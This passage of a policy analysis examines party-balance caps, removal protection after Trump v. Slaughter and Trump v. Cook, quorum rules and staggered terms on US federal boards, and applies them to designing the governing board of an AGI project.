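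Presidents have rarely used independents like this on boards with real power. Among 216 cross-party appointments to 23 boards between 1979 and 2014, Feinstein and Hemel found only seven independents. In three cases, a Democratic president chose a former aide to a Republican senator, and in another, the outgoing Republican member recommended the appointee. The only recorded complaint came when President Reagan put Mary Azcuenaga on the FTC in 1984, and a Democratic senator asked why he never picked independents for Republican seats.

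An older way around a party-balance cap was to appoint a friendly member of the other party. James Quello, who took a Democratic seat on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) under President Nixon, had given $1,100 to Nixon's reelection campaign. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that presidents of both parties had avoided appointing "honest-to-God" members of the other party.

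### Do caps produce members with different views?

Feinstein and Hemel tested whether that was still true. They identified 722 presidential appointees to the 23 boards, which included the FTC, the FCC, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They found scores for 578 of the appointees in a database that the political scientist Adam Bonica built from campaign donations.

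The database places donors close together if they give to similar candidates, and candidates close together if they attract similar donors. Scores run from −2 for the most liberal donors to 2 for the most conservative, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| President | Average score, own party's appointees | Average score, cross-party appointees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80 only) | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
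| Reagan | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| George H. W. Bush | 0.85 | −0.16 | 1.01 |
| Clinton | −0.88 | 0.75 | 1.62 |
| George W. Bush | 0.87 | −0.83 | 1.70 |
| Obama (2009–14 only) | −1.02 | 0.90 | 1.92 |

The Democrats Reagan appointed were, on average, almost exactly in the middle of the scale, while those George W. Bush appointed were nearly as far to the left as his Republican appointees were to the right. From 2000 to 2014, Democrats on these boards had much the same views whether a Democratic or a Republican president had appointed them, and the same was true of Republicans.

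They also compared the boards with cabinet secretaries, their deputies and other Senate-confirmed officials in posts without caps. Under Reagan and the first President Bush, each group formed a single cluster near the president's position. Under Clinton, a second, conservative cluster began to appear, but only on the boards. Under Obama, the boards had two clusters of similar size, near −1 and 1, while the other officials still formed one. Feinstein and Hemel conclude that caps had very little effect before Clinton. That conclusion seems slightly too strong, since Reagan's Democratic appointees were still 0.8 to the left of his Republican ones.

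This comparison cannot show what presidents would have done on the same boards without a cap, because nobody expects a president to fill half the cabinet with opponents. The National Labor Relations Board is a better test, because its cap is a custom from the 1950s rather than a law. Its cross-party appointees were about as far from the president as those on boards with a legal cap. Under Democratic presidents, they averaged 0.75, compared with 0.78 elsewhere.

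The custom therefore seems to have worked about as well as a statute. Some of the apparent effect of caps may come from an understanding between the parties that a drafter cannot write into law.

### Why the gap widened

Feinstein and Hemel attribute this to the parties sorting themselves by ideology. In the 1970s, a Republican president could find plenty of conservative Democrats, especially in the South, and a Democratic president could find liberal Republicans in the North. As these groups shrank, it became hard to find someone who was competent, shared the president's views and belonged to the other party.

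Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, give more credit to the Senate. They concluded that most cross-party commissioners were now committed to their own party's agenda, though they had suspected them of being turncoats. In their account, opposition senators delayed the president's nominees until he accepted genuine opponents for the opposition's seats. Senate Republicans, for example, held up Richard Holbrooke's nomination as ambassador to the United Nations to get Bradley Smith onto the Federal Election Commission. Devins and Lewis also cite figures from law professor Daniel Ho showing that the share of confirmations to these commissions made in batches, within two days of each other, rose from 24 percent before 1980 to 48 percent afterwards.

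Feinstein and Hemel's evidence suggests that the Senate was not responsible for the growing ideological distance between presidents and their cross-party appointees. If it were, the distance should be greater when the opposition is stronger there, but they found, if anything, the reverse. The distance grew by about 0.04 a year whether or not the opposition controlled the Senate, and Obama's Republican appointees became slightly more conservative after the Senate's 2013 rule change weakened the minority.

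These tests do not rule out Devins and Lewis's explanation. They measure how many seats the opposition had, but even a single senator could place a hold, and the custom of pairing nominees outlasted the 2013 change. The data also end in 2014, before the minority had lost most of its power to delay.

The disagreement affects how much a drafter can expect from a cap today. If party sorting produced the gap, cross-party appointees should remain genuine opponents as long as the parties stay far apart. If Senate bargaining produced the gap, caps have probably weakened since 2025, when the majority began confirming nominees in large groups.

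Both explanations also assume that the president fills the seat. A president who can't find a sympathetic Democrat may prefer to nominate nobody, and party sorting makes that more tempting. Feinstein and Hemel's averages cover only people who took office, so two empty opposition seats would not lower them.

### How far to trust the donation scores

Donations are an indirect measure of what someone thinks. One appointee in five had no score, and people who never give money to politicians may well be more moderate than those who do. Feinstein and Hemel also left out nine appointees whom official reports listed as independents. That is a small number, but appointing independents is one of the main ways to get around a cap.

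In surveys, donors say that a candidate's ideology matters most to them, which suggests that lawyers who hope for a seat don't donate just to look like loyal party members. Feinstein and Hemel also traced FCC commissioners' donations for eight years before and after appointment. If liberals had posed as Republicans to win Senate approval, their giving should have moved left once they were in office, but it did not.

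A stronger objection is that the candidates may have changed while the donors did not. Between 1980 and 2014, the average Republican and Democratic candidates moved apart by about 0.9 on the same scale. A donor who always gave to the same party's candidates would therefore look more extreme by 2014 without having changed any opinion. Feinstein and Hemel reply that donors could still find moderate candidates in 2014, and that a third of the FCC appointees in their data had given to both parties. So the growth in the gap is probably real but somewhat exaggerated.

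A single left-right scale also leaves out much of what a board decides. Two people with opposite scores might agree entirely about nuclear safety. On an AGI project board, the important differences between members may be how much risk they would accept to move faster and whether they would refuse an improper order from the president. Party membership is a poor guide to their risk tolerance but a better guide to whether they would refuse, as long as the other party still opposes the president.

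Finally, Congress chose which boards would have caps rather than assigning them at random, and all 23 boards also had fixed terms. Researchers therefore cannot fully separate the effect of a cap from the effects of fixed terms, custom and the growing distance between the parties.

### Do cross-party members change decisions?

Members with different views may still have no effect on what a board does. On a five-member board with a cap of three, the president's party can win every vote 3 to 2.

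Daniel Ho's 2007 study of the FCC shows that cross-party members at least vote differently. The FCC suited his method because its commissioners often disagreed in public, averaging 172 dissents and separate concurring opinions each, compared with 12 at the FTC and six at the SEC. Ho placed commissioners on a line according to how they voted, without having to decide which outcomes were liberal. According to Feinstein and Hemel, the most conservative commissioner was a Republican whom Clinton appointed, and the three most liberal were Democrats whom Reagan and the two Bushes appointed. A commissioner's party strongly predicted their votes even among appointees of presidents from the same party.

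*The Partisanship of Financial Regulators* (2023), by Joseph Engelberg and colleagues, measures partisanship by regulators' votes and by their use of phrases typical of one party in Congress. Partisanship at the SEC, which has a cap, reached its highest level in the 2010s as more partisan commissioners replaced less partisan ones, and it appeared in the text of new rules as well as in votes. The Federal Reserve's governors, who have no cap, stayed relatively nonpartisan. The two bodies differ in too many other ways to blame the cap for the SEC's greater partisanship, but the SEC's experience shows that a cap does not keep party politics off a board.

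Devins and Lewis argue that polarization gives the president more influence over a board once his party has a majority, because members of his own party now seldom break with him. A cap may therefore guarantee the opposition two members who share its views but lose every contested vote.

Those members can still influence the majority indirectly, by warning Congress or publishing a dissent that gives a court reasons to overturn the decision. The majority may moderate its plans to avoid either. To dissent effectively, members need information and staff, and the president must not be able to silence them by firing them, a problem for most boards since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

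The best evidence for such influence comes from federal appeals courts, which usually hear cases in panels of three judges chosen more or less at random. *Brief of Amici Curiae Professors Brian D. Feinstein and Daniel J. Hemel*, submitted to the Supreme Court in a case about Delaware's judges, summarizes this research. In one study of 155 D.C. Circuit decisions reviewing federal agencies, panels whose judges had all been appointed by presidents of the same party rejected 67 percent of the legal interpretations that went against their politics. Ideology had much less influence when one judge had been appointed by a president of the other party. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found a similar pattern across the appeals courts, and Richard Revesz found that a judge's vote in environmental cases depended heavily on who else was on the panel.

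Random assignment makes these results more convincing than any evidence on boards, but they may not fully apply to commissioners. Judges hold office for life and have to justify their rulings by legal reasoning, and a dissent can draw the attention of a higher court. A commissioner who owes the job to a party leader and wants another post may be less open to persuasion.

Psychological experiments give another reason to expect some effect. People who lean one way tend to become more extreme after discussing a question among themselves, partly because they hear few arguments on the other side. Mixed groups can become more moderate, although this effect is weaker on questions people have debated for years. The labor board's members have probably heard every argument about unions, but an AGI project board would face many unfamiliar questions. A mixed membership might therefore change more minds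 there, at least until the parties adopted fixed positions.

### Are the decisions better?

No study in this literature shows that caps lead to better decisions. Feinstein and Hemel say that theirs does not, and suggest that researchers could check whether courts overturn mixed boards' decisions less often or whether inspectors general criticize those boards less.

Less extreme decisions are not always better, because if one party is right about a danger, a compromise may leave the public less safe. A cap might even make members more partisan, because each would know that he or she held a party's seat. Sunstein and Miles suggest this could happen on courts with a required mix of parties.

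Even if a party-balance cap doesn't improve a board's ordinary decisions, it can help the board resist capture by giving a seat to someone who has a reason to object when a leader tries to misuse the board. There is fairly good evidence that caps have put such people on boards, at least from the mid-1990s to 2014.

### A tighter clause

Feinstein and Hemel say a simple cap works when the parties have coherent views and something restrains opportunistic appointments. When one party dominates both appointment and confirmation, it can fill its own quota and then appoint independents who favor it. A drafter should plan for that case because capture is also most likely then.

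A stricter clause for a five-member board might read:

> (a) No more than three members may be affiliated with the same political party.
>
> (b) A person is affiliated with a party if, at any time in the five years before appointment, he or she was registered with it, held office in it or stood for election as its candidate. A person who meets this test for two parties counts toward both.
>
> (c) For the purposes of this section, members keep that affiliation for as long as they serve.
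>
> (d) No appointment may take effect if members affiliated with one party would then outnumber all other members by more than one.

Paragraph (b) contains a look-back period, and (c) stops a change of registration from opening a seat. Together they would have prevented the maneuver at the Commission on Civil Rights, because both members would still have counted as Republicans in December 2004.

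Paragraph (d) deals with empty seats. On an empty board, a Republican president could appoint one Republican, but would then have to appoint someone from outside the party before adding another. At the FTC in late 2026, with two Republicans and three empty seats, a third Republican could not have joined until two people from outside the party had. Paragraph (d) makes (a) redundant, but (a) is worth keeping in case a court strikes down (d).

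Each paragraph has drawbacks. Many states do not register voters by party, so the test in (b) would miss some committed partisans. It would also count people who had sincerely left a party as members of it. A longer look-back period catches more evasion but leaves fewer candidates and fewer real independents to choose from.

Adding donations to the test would have caught James Quello, but it would also catch many people who give to both parties. A better rule would make nominees disclose their donations, party work and primary voting to the Senate, which could then judge whether a supposed member of the opposition party really is one.

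More detailed rules also give people who lose before the board more grounds to challenge its decisions in court. The statute could require that any challenge to a member's affiliation be filed within 60 days of the appointment, and keep the board's earlier decisions valid even if the challenge succeeds.

Paragraph (d) gives the opposition some leverage. If opposition senators can delay their own party's candidates, they can hold up the president's too. It does not constrain a president who wants the board idle, or who already has three loyal members and removes the other two. It also restricts the president's choice more than an ordinary cap does, so it is more exposed to the constitutional objections presidents have raised against caps.

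### Reserving seats for the opposition or for independents

Some states reserve seats for particular parties. In Ohio, each county's board of elections has two members from the party that won the most votes for governor and two from the party that came second. Reserving seats this way stops anyone from using independents to get around the cap, and the election result determines which parties qualify, but it excludes independents and members of other parties. Delaware's constitution had a similar rule for three of its courts, and a federal appeals court held that it violated freedom of association. The Supreme Court dismissed that case in 2020 without deciding the question. A reserved seat can still stay empty, so the rule also needs a provision like paragraph (d).

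Another option is to lower the cap and leave room for an independent. On a seven-member AGI project board, each party could have at most three members, so that neither could win a vote alone. But if the president nominates all seven, he can pick three members of his own party and a sympathetic independent, giving him four reliable votes on a board that looks balanced. A look-back period would exclude recent party members but not a loyal friend who had never joined. The independent seat is therefore safer on a body whose members Congress may let someone other than the president appoint.

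### Lists from opposition leaders

Opposition leaders are best placed to recognize a genuine member of their own party. They already recommend names by custom, and a statute could turn those recommendations into a formal list, which the president would still be free to reject.

Presidents have not always accepted the names. Feinstein and Hemel recount that Bob Dole, the Senate Republican leader, accused Clinton of ignoring his suggestions and choosing "Clinton Republicans". Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, complained in 2008 that the Bush White House had become intransigent after years of cooperation. Reid claimed that he had a statutory right to make recommendations, but he did not.

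A published list with a deadline would make this kind of refusal easier to see. If the opposition had named three qualified people and the seat was still empty six months later, the president could not plausibly blame a shortage of candidates.

The list may also bring more partisan members onto the board. According to one account that Feinstein and Hemel cite, earlier leaders often chose people with connections to their home states, while Mitch McConnell made a particular effort to place committed conservatives during Obama's presidency. Leaders may also use nominations to bargain for something unrelated. Jon Kyl, a former Republican whip, told Feinstein and Hemel that the minority is always looking for leverage and "nominations for anything work".

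To limit these drawbacks, the statute could require at least three candidates for each seat and set professional qualifications for them. For an AGI project board, it could also ask for candidates who are already eligible for a security clearance, because the administration could otherwise delay an opposition candidate for months without formally rejecting anyone.

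## Party-balance caps when the president can fire members at will

An opposition-party nominee confirmed to a federal board now keeps the seat only as long as the president allows. The case that settled this began when the president fired two FTC commissioners in March 2025.

### From the firings to *Trump v. Slaughter*

When President Trump took office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. The Democratic chair left, as is customary, leaving two members from each party. In March the president fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. According to the Supreme Court, he did not accuse either of them of neglect or misconduct, and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously.

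The president's nominee for the chair's old seat was already before the Senate and would have given the Republicans a three-to-two majority without the firings. The firings removed the two members who could have dissented.

Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the FTC to reinstate her. In September 2025 an appeals court refused to suspend that order, because the Supreme Court had answered the same question about the same agency 90 years earlier. The Supreme Court suspended the order anyway and took the case without waiting for the appeals court to decide the appeal.

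The old precedent was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the statute allowed. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It held that Congress could limit the president's power to fire commissioners because the FTC's work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's, and involved no executive power.

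On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC issues binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court, and that all three are executive powers. The majority reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to him, and that they can do so only if he can fire them at will. The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for the idea that an agency with no executive power might be treated differently.

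The majority mentioned party balance briefly, in a list of competing readings of *Humphrey's Executor*, one of which was that the precedent protected only boards balanced along party lines. The Court used the list to show that nobody knew how to apply the precedent. A cap therefore does nothing to save a removal clause. But the ruling did not strike down the FTC's cap. In a footnote, the Court noted that in earlier cases it had removed the invalid removal clause and left the rest of the statute in force.

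Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a dissent, which Justices Elena Kagan and Jackson joined, that a president can evade a party-balance cap "simply by firing all Commissioners of the opposite party", and that enough firings could reduce a commission to its chair. The majority did not dispute this prediction, but answered that independence was itself the problem because a board free of the president often falls under the influence of Congress.

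The Court did not define the limits of executive power, and the Congressional Research Service says the ruling may affect job protections for civil servants. The Court also did not decide whether its ruling covers specialist tribunals such as the Tax Court, which are called courts but lie outside the ordinary judiciary. That question matters for party caps because the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces has five judges, no more than three from one party, and they can be removed only for cause. It is one of the few federal bodies where a party cap and removal protection might survive together.

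Some well-known boards never had a removal clause. Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, lists seven, including the SEC and the FCC, in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter for the Integrity of Future Federal Commission Decisionmaking*. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in *Slaughter* that such boards had generally acted independently anyway. They relied on a shared assumption that presidents would not fire members over policy, but after the ruling a president has little reason to respect that assumption.

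### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom President Trump had tried to dismiss in August 2025 over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". The government argued only that the president had sufficient cause and did not claim that this clause was unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

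The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues, because the president had given her no proper notice or chance to respond. It also held that the clause was constitutional. The majority reasoned that the founding generation had kept monetary policy away from political interference, and that the Federal Reserve follows in the line of the First and Second Banks of the United States. The First Bank's directors answered only to private stockholders.

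That history is open to criticism, because President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832 and, as the Supreme Court recounts, the Federal Reserve dates only from 1913. An analysis in Just Security calls the history faulty and the contrast between the two rulings jarring. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between them. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so the distinction between the Federal Reserve and other agencies depends heavily on two justices.

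Only the Fed has this exception so far, and another board would probably need a predecessor from the country's first decades to qualify. The protection may also be limited. The Court required a serious cause but did not define one, and Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) notes that a president who makes the case more carefully could still succeed. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* is more optimistic, since a disagreement over policy does not count as cause. A president would at least have to find some misconduct and defend the finding in court.

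Members of ordinary regulatory boards with party-balance caps can no longer rely on protection from being fired at will. The only board that has clearly kept this protection does not have a party-balance cap.

An AGI project board is unlikely to qualify for the same treatment, and the president's claim to control the board would be stronger if the project had military uses. Even the dissenters in *Slaughter* accepted that courts could step in if Congress stopped a president from carrying out his own duties in war or foreign affairs. A drafter should assume that the president can fire every member of such a board who holds executive power.

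### What happened to party balance

In March 2025, the month of the FTC firings, the White House said it would not appoint Democrats. A party-balance cap can do little about that, as the results on five boards show.

| Board | Seats | Most from one party | What happened | Members remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | 5 | 3 | The president fired three Democrats in January 2025 | 1 Republican |
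| FTC | 5 | 3 | The president fired two Democrats in March 2025 | 2 Republicans at the time of the ruling |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | 5 | 3 | Members left during 2025, and the president did not fill the other four seats | 1 Republican |
| SEC | 5 | 3 | The last Democrat, Caroline Crenshaw, left in January 2026 | 3 Republicans |
| Election Assistance Commission | 4 | 2 | The last three members were fired or resigned in July 2026 | None |

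None of these boards exceeded its cap, even with every opposition member gone.

The president ended party balance at the SEC without firing anyone. Crenshaw's term had already expired, and he left her seat empty when she departed. Sharfman and Morgan, in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party*, write that the SEC's two vacancies have not been filled because he is unwilling to appoint Democrats. For-cause protection would have made no difference, since it covers only people who already hold a seat.

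The administration cited *Slaughter* as its authority for dismissing members of the Election Assistance Commission, which helps states run elections. It did so within weeks of the ruling, which formally concerned only the FTC. The commission needs three votes to act, so it could do nothing once it had no members.

Of the five, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board most resembles an inspection body for an AGI project. It reviews whether counterterrorism programs respect privacy, and its powers are mostly to investigate and advise. Its statute requires the president to consult the other party's leaders in Congress before choosing members from that party. These features did not keep its Democrats in office, because the president appoints all five members and the statute does not limit his power to remove them. With one member left and a quorum of three, the board could no longer issue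 formal reports. Congressional appointment would protect an inspection body better than an advisory role alone.

### How the quorum rule decides what a purge does

Some of these boards stopped working when they lost their Democratic members, while others continued with only Republicans. Kelliher attributes the difference to the quorum rule.

Some statutes set the quorum at a fixed number, such as three members of a five-member board. Others require only a majority of the members in office. If the statute has no quorum rule, the board can set its own or follow the common law, which also requires a majority of those in office. A board that counts only the members in office can operate with a single member, because one person is a majority of one. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates markets in futures and other derivatives, had done so for more than a year when Kelliher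 wrote.

Suppose a new president inherits a five-member board with three opponents and two members of his own party. He can fire all three opponents on his first day, and if the quorum is a majority of those in office, the remaining two can run the board.

If the statute requires three members for a quorum, firing all three opponents shuts the board down. A president who needs the board can instead fire two and keep the third, which preserves the quorum and gives his party a two-to-one majority. Kelliher expects the threat of dismissal to make the remaining opponent accommodating. But that member has some bargaining power, because the board loses its quorum if he or she leaves before the Senate confirms anyone else.

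A stated quorum therefore protects opposition members only while the president wants the board to act and has too few members of his own party to meet the quorum. If the quorum and the party cap are both three, he can eventually fill three seats with his own party and dismiss everyone else.

A departing president might also purge the opposition members, leaving only his own supporters on the board. The next president, if from the other party, would then have no ally on the board to name as chair. If the new president fired everyone, the board would have no members until the Senate confirmed replacements, which could take months, or longer if the opposition controlled the Senate.

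Kelliher also warns that a president could challenge stated quorums in court, arguing that if the Constitution guarantees the power to fire members, Congress may not penalize its use by shutting the agency down. No court has accepted this argument. It seems weaker than the one in *Slaughter*, because a quorum leaves the president free to fire anyone and to nominate replacements the same day.

### Are the caps themselves constitutional?

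Sharfman and Morgan, who correctly predicted the ruling, think the Supreme Court would let a president ignore a cap. They argue that if Congress cannot limit whom the president fires, it cannot narrow the group from which he appoints, because both kinds of rule divide an executive power that belongs to one person. On their view, the president could fill the SEC's two empty seats with Republicans if the Senate agreed.

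Some of the language in *Slaughter* supports the case against party-balance caps. The Supreme Court said that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" the president with people "with whom he cannot work". It also quoted *Myers v. United States*, the 1926 case it relied on most, which treats appointment and removal together as parts of the president's control over the executive branch.

The opposing argument is that appointment and removal are separate questions. The Constitution mentions removal only by impeachment, but it gives detailed rules for appointment. The president nominates, the Senate must consent, and Congress creates the office. Sotomayor's dissent uses this point to attack the removal ruling, but the point is at least as good a defense of caps, because the power to create an office normally includes some say over who is fit to hold it.

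Qualification rules also have a long history. Justice Louis Brandeis, who dissented in *Myers*, collected many examples going back to the first Congresses. They included rules on citizenship, residence, professional experience and habitual moderation in drinking alcohol. Some required political balance. Presidents had signed and followed these laws, he wrote, unlike the removal limit in *Myers*.

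*Slaughter* may even have made caps easier to defend, because a cap no longer forces the president to work with any particular person. Before the ruling, a president who had to appoint someone from outside his party might have had to keep that person for seven years. Now he can choose anyone outside his party and fire the appointee at any time.

The weak point in this defense is that a cap excludes people because of their politics, whereas a requirement such as ten years of experience in computer security concerns their ability to do the job. A cap also excludes the people most likely to share the president's aims. The Justice Department has objected to party requirements since at least 1989, and a court that sees a board mainly as the president's staff would probably find them hard to justify. The case against caps does not follow from *Slaughter* as directly as Sharfman and Morgan suggest,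 but a drafter cannot be confident that the present Court would uphold one.

Kelliher reports that a dispute over qualifications has already arisen from President Trump's appointments to the Commission of Fine Arts and the National Capital Planning Commission, which oversee design and planning in Washington. If courts decide that qualification requirements burden the president's power too much, challenges to party-balance caps could follow. A new statute should keep the rest of the board's rules in force if a court strikes down the cap.

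### Who could sue over a broken cap

If the president appointed a fourth Republican to the SEC and the Senate confirmed the appointment, anyone challenging it would need standing, which means showing a concrete injury of their own. Sharfman and Morgan doubt that anyone could show one. A Democrat who had hoped for the seat has no right to a nomination. A company under investigation would have to prove that a board of five Republicans treated it differently than a board of three Republicans and two Democrats would have, which they consider almost impossible.

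They are probably right about the disappointed candidate but too pessimistic about the company. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court let a law firm challenge a demand for documents without proving that a differently structured agency would have acted otherwise. The comparison is imperfect because that case concerned a constitutional defect, while breaking a cap violates a statute. But a company facing a fine could still argue that a member who imposed it did not lawfully hold office. The argument would be strongest if that member had cast the deciding vote.

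Empty seats are much harder to litigate. Kelliher thinks even a law requiring the president to nominate opposition members by a deadline would probably not survive a veto or a court challenge. Because a president can get what he wants by leaving seats empty, he has little reason to break a party cap openly and risk losing in court.

### What the Senate can do under divided government

The Senate can refuse a nominee without having standing to sue. Kelliher expects a Senate controlled by the opposition to reject people whose only qualification is loyalty, and to hold up the president's candidates until he pairs them with candidates from the other party. Kelliher therefore thinks divided government could produce better commissioners than one-party control.

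The Senate's bargaining power again depends on the quorum. If one loyal member can run the board alone, the president may not care whether the Senate confirms anyone else, but if the board needs three members to act and he has only two, he has to make a deal with the Senate to get a third confirmed.

The order of confirmations then matters. Suppose a board with a quorum of three has two members, both from the president's party. If the Senate confirms one more member from each party, the president can fire the opposition member and still have a quorum. If it confirms only the opposition member, firing that person leaves the board without a quorum and shuts it down. An opposition Senate should therefore avoid confirming enough of the president's supporters to make a quorum by themselves.

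This works only if the president wants the board to function. It also leaves two seats on the board empty, so one illness or resignation could stop all work. And the Senate can lose its leverage at the next election, while the president keeps the power to fire members.

When the president's party controls the Senate, a cap depends on whether a few of its senators are willing to defend it. They may object more to an open breach than to an empty seat, because confirming a fourth Republican would require each of them to vote for an appointment the statute forbids, while leaving a seat vacant requires no vote.

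### What a cap still does

A president who obeys the cap and wants to fill all five seats on a board still has to choose two people from outside his party. He is more likely to want a full board if the workload is heavy or the quorum is four than if three members can do everything.

A cap can also make a takeover more visible. If cross-party members are already in office, the president has to dismiss them by name, and the public can see when he did it and what they had been working on. If he fired an overseer of an AGI project the day before a vote on military use, Congress and the press would have an obvious reason to ask questions. This warning would be useful only if someone outside the board could act on it quickly.

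Cross-party members can still warn Congress and publish dissents while in office. But they now know that they may lose their seats for dissenting, and members who object least may stay in office longest.

A cap is therefore still worth including in a statute, because it has little downside and a later president or Senate may choose to honor it. But it should not be the only safeguard against one party acting alone. On a board that uses executive power, that protection now comes mainly from rules that prevent the board from acting without its cross-party members.

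## Setting term lengths and staggering them

Staggered terms are meant to make a new president wait before choosing a majority of a board. A president who fires members does not have to wait, so staggering now matters most at the Federal Reserve, on boards whose members the president does not appoint, and under presidents who do not fire sitting members.

If a board is always full, the number of appointments in one presidency is:

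seats × years in office ÷ average years of service

If every member serves exactly one full term, a president makes about 2.9 appointments in four years to the FTC, which has five commissioners with seven-year terms (5 × 4 ÷ 7). The Federal Reserve Board has seven governors with fourteen-year terms, so a president makes two (7 × 4 ÷ 14). Conversable Economist's *Turnover on the Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2014) describes the design as intended to give a president one new appointment every two years.

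The FTC's terms end in five consecutive years out of every seven, so the number ending during a four-year presidential term varies from two to four. It is four when the presidential term starts in either of two years in the seven-year cycle, and the president can then fill a majority of the seats even if no commissioner resigns. At the Fed, one term ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year. A drafter can get such regular gaps by making the term equal to the number of seats multiplied by the gap, so five seats with a two-year gap need ten-year terms.

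Even when terms end at regular intervals, a president can appoint a majority if the terms are too short. The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, has three board members with six-year terms, one of which ends every two years, according to a court opinion on FindLaw. A president who serves four years can therefore fill two of the three seats. Adding seats would barely help, because the share of seats a president fills equals the president's years in office divided by the years each member serves. To keep a four-year president below a majority on average, members must serve more than about 6.7 years on a five-seat board and more than seven on a seven-seat board. For a president who serves eight years, those minimums double. Even on the Fed's intended schedule, an eight-year president appoints a fourth governor, and so a majority of the seven-seat board, after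 about seven years.

### How long governors really stay

Few governors serve close to fourteen years. Leubsdorf (2025), in *Federal Reserve Board*, calculates that governors who left the board after its 1936 reorganization had served 6.9 years on average, with a median of 5.3. Using the average in the formula gives 7 × 4 ÷ 6.9, or about 4.1 appointments in four years, which is about twice the intended number and a majority of the board.

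As a rough check, Leubsdorf's list of appointments shows that the presidents from Carter to Biden appointed 45 new governors in 48 years, or 3.75 every four years. This is lower than the formula predicts, partly because seats were often vacant. All seven were filled only about 40 percent of the time between August 1979 and August 2025. The rate also varied a great deal between presidents. Eisenhower appointed four new governors in eight years, exactly the intended rate, while Carter appointed six in four years.

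The average is low partly because, as the Bipartisan Policy Center points out, most governors inherit the remainder of somebody else's term, not because every governor quits halfway through. One early departure therefore tends to produce two short periods of service. The formula also counts every appointment equally, whether it lasts fourteen years or a few months.

### How soon a new president gains a majority

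A president usually needs to fill far fewer than half the seats to gain a majority. On a five-member board where no party may hold more than three seats, a new president who succeeds one from the other party will often inherit two members of their own party, so replacing one opponent gives that party a majority.

Devins and Lewis measured how long this took on 12 commissions, from Warren Harding's presidency to George W. Bush's first term.

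| What the president gained | Average time |
|---|---|
| A majority from the president's party, all cases | 9–10 months |
| The same, after a president of the same party | 1–2 months |
| The same, after a president of the other party | 13–14 months |
| A majority whom the president had personally appointed | 26 months |

The third row is the best measure of how much delay staggering causes when power changes hands. The delay is little more than a quarter of a presidential term, which is short given that board terms last five to seven years.

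The wait would be shorter still if vacancies came at random. New presidents found more empty seats when the presidency had changed parties than when it had stayed with the same party, but their own party had held most of those seats. Departing presidents had tended to give members of their own party the terms that would last longest into the next administration. New presidents therefore had to refill their own party's seats before they could increase its share of the board.

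Devins and Lewis found that presidents were taking longer than before to gain party majorities on commissions, though they had expected the opposite. Clinton and George W. Bush needed about 20 months on average, because confirmations had slowed and opposition members were staying longer. The figures end in 2004 and cover presidents who mostly waited for seats to open, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a president could gain a majority by firing members in the first months. They also exclude the Fed, where Kennedy and Nixon never obtained a majority.

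### Why members leave early

Chairs are especially likely to leave early. At the FTC, chairs customarily leave after the White House changes hands, which gives the new president a seat to fill as well as the choice of chair. Fed chairs and vice chairs hold those posts for four-year terms and may have many years left as governors when they lose them. Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, notes that in recent decades they have tended not to stay. A former chair who stays has one vote and works under a successor who may be undoing the former chair's policies.

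Outside jobs can also lead board members to leave early. Experienced regulators can often earn more in the industries they supervise. Many Fed governors are professors, and the Bipartisan Policy Center says their universities typically let them take only two or three years of leave before they lose tenure.

Some members also time their departure. After a change of party in the White House, members from the new president's party left about 11 months before their terms ended, on average, while opposition members left about four and a half months early. Devins and Lewis think the opposition members stayed longer because leaving would let the president fill their seats. Members of the president's party can leave sooner without that worry, since an ally will choose their successors.

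Finally, a government can pressure board members. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into then Fed chair Jerome Powell's Senate testimony about renovating the Fed's headquarters. According to CBS News' *Senate confirms Kevin Warsh as Fed governor*, a judge threw out the subpoenas after finding that their purpose was to "harass" Powell into lowering interest rates or resigning. Prosecutors deny trying to intimidate him.

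### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Governor Adriana Kugler resigned on 8 August 2025, less than six months before her term ended. In September the Senate confirmed Stephen Miran, a White House adviser, for the rest of the term. Kugler's early departure changed the appointment schedule little, because President Trump was due to fill her seat in early 2026 anyway. Miran's term ended in January, and he stayed as a holdover.

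Powell's choice mattered more. His term as chair ended on 15 May 2026, but his term as governor runs until January 2028. The chair must be a governor, and no seat was empty. The Senate therefore confirmed Kevin Warsh to Miran's seat on 12 May, 51 to 45, and as chair the next day. ABA Banking Journal's *Miran resigns from Federal Reserve Board* (2026) reported that Miran submitted his resignation on 14 May, effective when Warsh was sworn in. Warsh took office on 22 May.

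If Powell had left the board, Warsh could have taken Powell's seat while Miran kept his own. Trump would then have appointed four of the seven governors. Instead, he has appointed three, two of them in his first term.

| Governor | Appointed as governor by | Term ends in January | Who is due to choose the next full-term governor |
|---|---|---|---|
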